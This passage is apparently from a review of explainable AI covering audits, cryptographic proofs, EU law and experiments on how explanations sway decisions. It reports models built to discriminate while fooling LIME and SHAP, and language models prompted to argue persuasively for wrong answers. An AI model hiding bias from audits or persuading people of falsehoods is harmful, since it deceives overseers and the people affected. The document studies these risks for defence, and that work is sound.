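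Auditing may be easier on real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors, which tries to make each rule cover a large region, can be audited for tables with few features. Their results don't cover SHAP, because its scores don't come with a region or a rule to check. They conclude that, for complex models with many features, customers and charities cannot verify explanations from the outside and an auditor needs more access to the model.

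They also stress that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Every case the auditor found could agree with the letter about the £45,000 income, and the letter could still be misleading.

### Proving that the bank followed the agreed procedure

Cryptography can let people check an explanation while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the bank first publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later substitute different weights that match it. The bank can commit to the settings of the explanation method in the same way, or publish them.

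With each decision, the bank then sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. The applicant's computer checks the proof. If it is valid, she knows that the explanation describes the committed model and that the bank ran LIME as agreed.

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the sum of the two numbers determines the copies. Neither side can then control which copies are used. The proof also covers the model's output for every copy.

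Proving every step of LIME's fitting procedure would be slow, so the proof only shows that the explanation is close to the best possible one. The bank supplies a lower bound for the quantity that LIME minimises. If the bound is 5.00 and the explanation achieves 5.02, no other explanation could be more than 0.02 lower.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data with 14 to 23 features. For standard LIME with 300 altered copies, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes took almost five minutes per proof. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these figures are of little use for estimating the time and storage that large models would need. Converting the weights to a form that the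 proof software could handle also reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent.

An explanation with a valid proof can still be uninformative, because LIME, even when the bank runs it correctly, can describe a highly non-linear model badly. Yadav and colleagues also warn that the system cannot help if the bank has trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Detecting that would require a proof of how the bank trained the model, which is a separate area of research.

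The choice of procedure matters as much as the proof. A similar system could certify a counterfactual search that changes only income. The applicant would receive a valid proof with her letter about £45,000 but still not learn about the 15 points for men. Someone other than the bank would have to decide which features the search must cover.

### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving an explanation that appeared to be false. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", though the information it sent her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that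 this information was "contrary to the facts".

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation, and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what it did require. In February 2025 the Court held that people subject to such decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation".

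Its requirements address both senses of quasi-explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", which rules out a convincing account of some other calculation. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The company cannot meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step, and the system's complexity does not excuse it. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data, a kind of counterfactual explanation.

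That suggestion could leave room for cherry-picking, but the ruling also limits it. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the explanation is meant to help her contest the decision. A letter that mentions only income, when the model also uses sex, seems to fall short on both counts, but she has no way of knowing what it left out.

The Austrian court had asked whether she must be able to verify the explanation herself. An expert it appointed had recommended giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year. The Court's answer does not include a right to such a list, but it requires a company claiming trade secrecy to hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. Under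 the GDPR, the authority can also demand all the information it needs for its work, so it may be able to obtain the kind of access Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary.

The EU's AI Act adds another right in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision if an organisation based that decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* confirms that systems that assess people's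 creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 does not prescribe an explanation method or a test of faithfulness.

It is less clear when people can use this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind apply only from 2 December 2027.

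Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, gives the same start date for provisions that the amendment did not postpone. But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that it has no duty under Article 86 until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to delay it. An applicant refused by a fully automated system can already rely on the GDPR right, which does not depend on this timetable.

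## What do misleading explanations do to people's decisions?

The EU's rules assume that people can use an explanation to judge a decision. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system's advice, but only sometimes make them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Why weak explanations satisfy

People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain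 the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that a shallow explanation can seem deep to someone who believes its source is an authority. A loan officer who has used a credit model for years could make both mistakes. She might discover how little she understands only if she tried to predict the model's next decision from its explanations.

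A famous experiment seems to show that an explanation can persuade people without containing a reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people about to use a university photocopier. An experimenter asked to go first, giving either no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person.

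| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but made no difference for large ones. Popular accounts usually leave out the result for large favours. The groups were very small. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason's effect was 33 percentage points larger for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points. He concludes that the data are too noisy to support confident claims.

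A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), failed. People at copying machines agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they apparently listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues attached empty explanations to an intelligent system's food recommendations. Users reported about as much trust as they did with real explanations. This small study of trust did not establish that the empty explanations led to worse choices.

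*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people accept the wrong kind of explanation. Participants saw answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and mathematics questions. Some also saw the reasoning R1 had written before answering, while others saw a justification written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. In 83 per cent of cases, participants said that V3's justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own reasoning. V3's justification may have been a good argument, but it was a quasi-explanation, in the broad sense, of how R1 reached its answer.

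### Trust, understanding and accuracy

An explanation can affect how much people trust a system, how well they understand it and how often they make the right decision with its help. Studies often measure only one of these, and raising one may not raise the others.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that AI advice alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Palod and colleagues cite two related findings. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing a system's confidence brought people's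 trust closer to the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

Accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a loan officer has to accept or overrule a model that recommends either approval or refusal, so that overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. Then

joint accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b),

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is how often she accepts the right ones and b is how often she accepts the wrong ones. Suppose a is 70 per cent and b is 50 per cent without explanations, and that explanations raise both by 10 points. She has become more trusting but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Yet her accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same:

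| Share of recommendations that are right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 52% |

An experiment in which the model is usually right can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look useful. To detect this, researchers have to report a and b separately.

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In their tasks, the people and the AI were about equally accurate and did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models, whose explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

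### When the explanation reveals the fault and people miss it

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

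The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help. They then saw a model's predictions for six more, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
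| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, a statistically insignificant improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have had a moderate benefit or none, but they almost certainly did not recover the whole loss.

These heatmaps were faithful to the model. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a model that gave older patients a high risk of pneumonia had learned to predict age. The heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, and areas outside the lungs. Clinicians could have concluded that the model was not detecting pneumonia, but some still diagnosed it in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means. For clinicians who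 could not interpret the coloured areas, the heatmap was a quasi-explanation in the narrow sense, even though it was faithful.

Heatmaps also seem to add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) at low risk of bias, so the evidence from medical imaging is thin.

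### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Viewers have to interpret a heatmap themselves, but a language model can write a complete argument. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether such arguments change people's minds about everyday matters, which most people know something about. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against the correct answer, and do the same for one wrong answer. They then collected 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), and compared them with earlier ratings made without arguments.

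Arguments for wrong answers raised the answers' ratings by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and 0.45 on general questions. Arguments against correct answers had a larger effect, lowering the answers' ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points respectively. Surprisingly, arguments for correct answers also lowered the answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers may take this to mean it is only plausible.

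In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in answers to 40 questions. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written an explanation in support of each one. After each rating, participants gave their main reason for it. They cited the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases, and in those cases average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they cited their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

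The small gap between 4.59 and 4.53 is less alarming than it looks, because people who notice an error will probably credit their own knowledge. The errors in cases where people credit the explanation are therefore mostly ones they missed. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. Fan and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so their results do not show how much trust the explanations added.

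Trust varied with the subject and difficulty of the question. In mathematics and logic, average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.95 for wrong ones, but in biology and medicine people trusted wrong answers (5.10) more than right ones (4.76). People trusted wrong answers over a point less than right ones when the questions were easy, but no less when they were hard. Explanations that gave citations and statistics in a neutral tone were especially persuasive, and flattering or empathetic explanations were generally less persuasive than neutral ones.

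In both experiments, the researchers told the language models which answer to defend, and Fan and colleagues also discarded the explanations that another model rated least trustworthy. The results therefore show how persuasive a model can be when somebody, such as a dishonest company, wants it to support a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues go slightly too far in citing both experiments as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong, because neither experiment tested how persuasive models are when they explain their own mistakes.

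Danry and colleagues (2025) used news headlines to study deliberate deception. Language models labelled headlines as true or false, sometimes wrongly, and either explained the label or gave it alone. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or unexplained wrong labels did. The deceptive explanations were less effective when their logic was invalid. People therefore responded to what the explanations contained, which counts against a simple reading of the photocopier experiment.

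Misleading explanations can also do harm when the advice itself is correct. In 2024, Cabitza and colleagues gave people correct advice on logic puzzles together with misleading explanations, and found that the explanations could lead people to answer wrongly without checking the advice. A company that tests only its model's accuracy would miss this harm.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues used real mistakes by DeepSeek R1. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, and gave them questions from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, which few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

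| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Justification by V3 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against, by V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that both the reasoning and the one-sided justification persuade people without informing them. Their data support this only for the justification, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The groups are also too small for firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and the justification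 raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than 4 points.

Participants who found R1's reasoning helpful were worse at judging the answers it accompanied than those who found it unhelpful. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, while those who found the reasoning unhelpful accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

### Studies in which explanations helped

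The clearest positive result from medicine is for explanations that give a step-by-step argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

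Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which every form of advice was equally right or wrong, the reasoning group scored 94.0 per cent and the diagnosis-only group 89.6 per cent, not a significant difference. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. The reasoning group still did better in a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct.

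One comparison does not support Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time with or without the reasoning. The comparison is rough because the wrong cases were not all the same in the two groups.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. This means p was 1 in the loan officer's formula, so anything that made people trust the advice more would have made them more accurate.

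*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* provides better evidence because it includes wrong advice. People without medical training interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In some cases, a person who was wrong at first switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's wrong answer. Persuasion alone cannot produce this result. The paper suggests that the explanations led people to reflect on their own decisions.

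These readers could compare the explanation with the report in front of them. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had the X-ray, but they first had to work out what a highlighted bone implied about the model. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly could not check the answer at all. These differences suggest that an explanation is most useful when it points to something the reader can check, though the studies also differ in task, participants and type of model.

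### Making errors cheaper to find

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, checking a suggested exit took a lot of effort. An explanation that marked the route made checking much easier, and people then followed fewer wrong suggestions. How much they relied on wrong suggestions also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit and do not always accept explanations mindlessly.

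A loan officer can check "the payslip for March shows £2,100, not £2,500" in seconds. A score of 0.4 for income would take her much longer, if she could check it at all. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. But citations were also among the most persuasive features in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the answers they supported were mostly wrong. Citations protect only readers who follow them up, so Fan and colleagues propose that software should check each citation and number and label it as verified or unverifiable, though they have not tested this.

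### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before the AI can influence them. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people. Participants either made their own decision first, waited for the advice, or saw it only if they asked. These procedures made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, compared with simply showing them advice and an explanation.

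People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings would tend to choose a less effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from these designs. Palod and colleagues note that participants in such experiments who can solve the task themselves may ignore the explanation, which makes it hard to isolate its effect.

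### Arguments on both sides

Miller proposed in 2023 that decision-support systems should stop recommending an answer and instead give evidence for and against each option the user is considering. A doctor, for example, would weigh the evidence for several diagnoses without having to accept or reject the machine's choice. Miller did not test the proposal in an experiment.

Palod and colleagues tested a similar approach, although their participants still saw the model's answer. Arguments for and against the answer were the only addition that both raised acceptance of right answers and noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong ones, from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, though that drop is only about one standard error. Participants found the two-sided version helpful in 72.4 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for the one-sided justification.

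In Palta and colleagues' experiment, seeing arguments for and against an answer made people worse at telling correct answers to everyday questions from wrong ones. Without arguments, people rated correct answers to social questions about 1.8 points higher on average than wrong ones. With one argument for and one against, the gap shrank to 1.0. On general questions, it shrank from 1.9 to 1.5. This was mainly because people rated correct answers lower, while their ratings of wrong answers barely changed.

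Prior knowledge may explain the difference. Most people already know the answer to an everyday question, so a fluent argument against it can only introduce doubt. When split by familiarity, the results of Palod and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Among people who thought they could solve a question given time, arguments on both sides raised accuracy from 47.4 to 64.0 per cent. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, accuracy was 80.0 per cent with no explanation and 61.5 per cent with both arguments, although these groups were very small.

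Listing alternatives is not enough to stop people from following wrong advice, either. Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of radiologists five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, these doctors still chose it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, at least twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The list gave only reasons for each diagnosis, whereas Miller's proposal also requires reasons against it.

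### Warnings, training and experience

General warnings tend to make people more cautious about all advice. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) in which several interventions, including a disclaimer, reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers but did not make reliance more appropriate overall. For example, if 80 per cent of the recommendations the loan officer receives are right, and a warning makes her accept both right and wrong ones 10 percentage points less often, her accuracy falls from 66 to 60 per cent.

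Specific warnings may work better, but only if people also have an explanation they can use to confirm the warning, such as the concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study of spurious cues.

Receiving bad advice does little to teach people to distrust it. Three-quarters of the answers in Fan and colleagues' experiment were wrong, yet average trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree distinguished right answers from wrong ones by nearly 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for those with less formal education. This difference may reflect subject knowledge more than skill in reading explanations. If so, a short course on interpreting AI explanations would not reproduce it.

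## Can explanations added after training be made more reliable?

Experience in reading explanations helps little if the explanations misdescribe the model. Researchers have proposed several fixes for post hoc methods, but each addresses a particular fault and leaves others unresolved.

### Putting intervals on the scores

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, both rely on randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same loan application can highlight different features. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces versions of the two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that calculate a range for each feature's score. The range should contain the score with a chosen probability, usually 95 per cent.

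Suppose a bank runs BayesLIME with 100 altered copies. Income scores 0.30 (with an interval from 0.18 to 0.42) and debts score 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36). Because the intervals overlap heavily, the bank cannot tell which feature matters more, and another run might reverse the order. Neither interval includes zero, so both scores are probably positive. With 2,000 copies, income scores 0.29 (0.26 to 0.32) and debts score 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25). The intervals no longer overlap, so the bank can rank income first. Slack and colleagues show the same pattern for a defendant in the COMPAS data. No feature was clearly the most important with 100 copies, but the defendant's sex clearly was with 2,000.

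The method also estimates how many more copies the bank needs:

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W / 1.96)²] − S.

Here S is the number of copies so far, s² is the weighted squared error of the linear model on those copies, π̄ is their average weight, and W is the largest acceptable margin on either side of a score. If s² is 0.04, π̄ is 0.5 and S is 200, a margin of 0.05 requires about 290 more copies. A margin of 0.025 requires about 1,770 more, because halving the margin quadruples the total number of copies needed. For images of a handwritten 4, the number needed at the higher levels of certainty ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed number will be too small for some images and larger than necessary for others.

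Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 copies and counting how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. Depending on the data, BayesLIME's 95 per cent intervals contained that score in 91.4 to 97.2 per cent of cases, and BayesSHAP's in 87.9 to 98.4 per cent.

But the score from 10,000 copies is only the weight in the best linear model, which may describe the black box badly. Suppose a model flags an application if exactly one of two documents is missing. If all copies count equally, the best linear model gives both documents a score of zero. More copies narrow the intervals around zero, although the output depends entirely on the two documents. The result is a very precise quasi-explanation in the broad sense. Slack and colleagues therefore also estimate how far the linear model's outputs are from the black box's. A bank that reports only the intervals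 would leave out this estimate, which is the more important warning.

The intervals do not make the scores more stable either, because BayesLIME's central estimate equals LIME's ordinary score when both use the same copies. Slack and colleagues found that explanations of similar inputs were 53 per cent more stable on average, but in that test they also chose the copies differently, concentrating on those whose outputs the linear model was least certain about.

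### Smoothing

A heatmap can also change when developers retrain the network on different data. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging over noisy copies of the image:

smoothed gradient at x = average of ∇f(x + z),

where z is noise with standard deviation σ.

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared their heatmaps for the same test images. With plain gradients, the structural similarity of the two maps averaged 0.163. Smoothing raised this to 0.227 and doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels from 6.1 to 12.2 per cent, but the maps were still very different. Smoothing also increased the overlap for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, but structural similarity fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846.

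Smoothing that makes the map more stable can also move it further from the unsmoothed map. Ye and Farnia prove that as σ rises, the upper limit on how much the map depends on the training data falls, while the upper limit on how far it can move from the unsmoothed map rises in proportion to σ. Their experiments showed the same trade-off.

Suppose a bank's model steadily raises the chance of approval by 0.3 between incomes of £39,500 and £40,500 and is flat elsewhere. A retrained version has the same rise between £40,600 and £41,600. At £40,000, the slope is 0.3 per £1,000 in the first model and zero in the second. Averaging the slope evenly over incomes from £37,500 to £42,500 gives 0.06 per £1,000 for both models, so the explanations agree. But an applicant with £40,000 who relied on the average slope would wrongly expect a £100 raise to help her under the second model.

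Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is narrower than faithfulness to the model. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Yeh and colleagues showing that, under certain conditions, smoothing does not make an attribution less accurate about changes across a neighbourhood. The value of 0.06 is correct as an average over the range of incomes, but wrong only as a description of what happens at £40,000. Ye and Farnia suggest less smoothing to find out why a network misclassified an image, and more to learn about the world from the network, such as which signs in an eye photograph indicate anaemia.

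### Using only plausible inputs

LIME and KernelSHAP change features separately, so they may test a credit model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation's scores. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic data but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations looked harmless.

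The obvious repair is to fill in missing features only with values that could plausibly occur alongside the known ones. Aas and colleagues estimate these values with standard statistical distributions, and Frye and colleagues train a generative model to produce them. This makes the deception harder, because the black box no longer receives implausible inputs that distinguish a test from normal use. However, the analyst now depends on a second model, whose errors will affect the scores.

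Even a perfect second model can attribute influence to a feature that the black box does not use. Suppose half of all applicants have a current account with the bank, and only they have the bank's debit card, which comes with every account. The black box outputs 1 for applicants with an account and 0 for everyone else, and its formula does not include the card. An applicant with both gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

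If the analyst knows only that the applicant has the card and fills in the account independently, half the copies have an account and the average output stays at 0.5. The card adds nothing, so its Shapley score is zero and the account gets the full 0.5. If the analyst uses only plausible applicants, everyone with the card also has an account, so knowing about the card raises the average output to 1. The card therefore adds 0.5 when it is considered first and nothing when it is considered second, for a score of 0.25. The account also gets 0.25.

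The same calculation for two other models shows what has happened:

| Model's formula | Scores with independent values | Scores with plausible values |
|---|---|---|
| Account only | Account 0.5, card 0 | Account 0.25, card 0.25 |
| Card only | Account 0, card 0.5 | Account 0.25, card 0.25 |
| Average of the two | Account 0.25, card 0.25 | Account 0.25, card 0.25 |

All three models give the same output for every real applicant, so an explanation that uses only real applicants cannot distinguish between the models. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to know what a debit card reveals about the likely decision, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether the formula contains a prohibited feature, because a model that ignores the feature could appear to use it. The auditor can find out by choosing feature values independently of each other, but this means testing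 the model on people who do not exist.

Sarpong and Commey recommend independent values as the default for tree models. When features have a meaningful structural link, as the account and card do, they recommend discussing the scores based on plausible values as well. They cite a proof by Janzing and colleagues that the two kinds of score can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated.

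### When methods disagree

Running several methods to catch errors can produce conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. When comparing explanations, they mainly looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores were not comparable across methods.

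Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of top features that are in both explanations and have the same position. Suppose LIME's top three features are, in order, income, debts and age, and SHAP's are debts, income and job tenure. Feature agreement is then 2/3 and rank agreement is zero.

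They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. For news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

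Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while SHAP measures the difference from a baseline, so the two can rank income differently and both be right. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then to compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and to measure the sampling error of each method. The methods really disagree only if these checks find no difference.

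Practitioners seem to choose between explanations less systematically. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons were that one method was inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility.

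Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86 per cent of responses, which is only 12 people.

Agreement between methods is not strong evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model, because the methods may share a flaw. On the COMPAS data, gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and both multiply by the input's values. If those values dominate the result, as they can in images, two matching heatmaps provide little more evidence than one. LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual search all give importance to suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions but are not themselves associated with the outcome. A doctor who consulted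 all three would become more confident that such a variable is associated with the disease when it isn't.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as a setting that developers can control while training the model. The methods might then agree because the model has become easier to describe, or because they now make the same mistake. Another measure of agreement would not distinguish these cases, but a removal test or a planted cue would help.

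### Explanations with a guarantee

Formal methods avoid sampling error by proving a statement about the model. A formal sufficient explanation is a set of features X that fixes the output. If v is the applicant's data, then

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. Another sufficient set may still have fewer features.

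Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare such sets with Shapley scores. One of their examples works well as a lending rule. A model approves anyone who has a regular income and also has either savings or a guarantor. An applicant has savings but no regular income and no guarantor, so the model refuses her. Her lack of income is sufficient for the refusal, whatever the other two features are. The other two are not sufficient even together, because the model would approve her if she had an income. The Shapley scores below assume that all eight combinations of features are equally likely:

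| Feature | Her value | Part of a minimal sufficient set? | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | No | Yes | −0.417 |
| Guarantor | No | No | −0.042 |
| Savings | Yes | No | 0.083 |

Savings get a positive score because the model approves two of the four combinations with savings, but only three of all eight. Yet as long as she has no income, changing her savings or guarantor cannot alter the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva call these two features irrelevant and consider their non-zero scores misleading.

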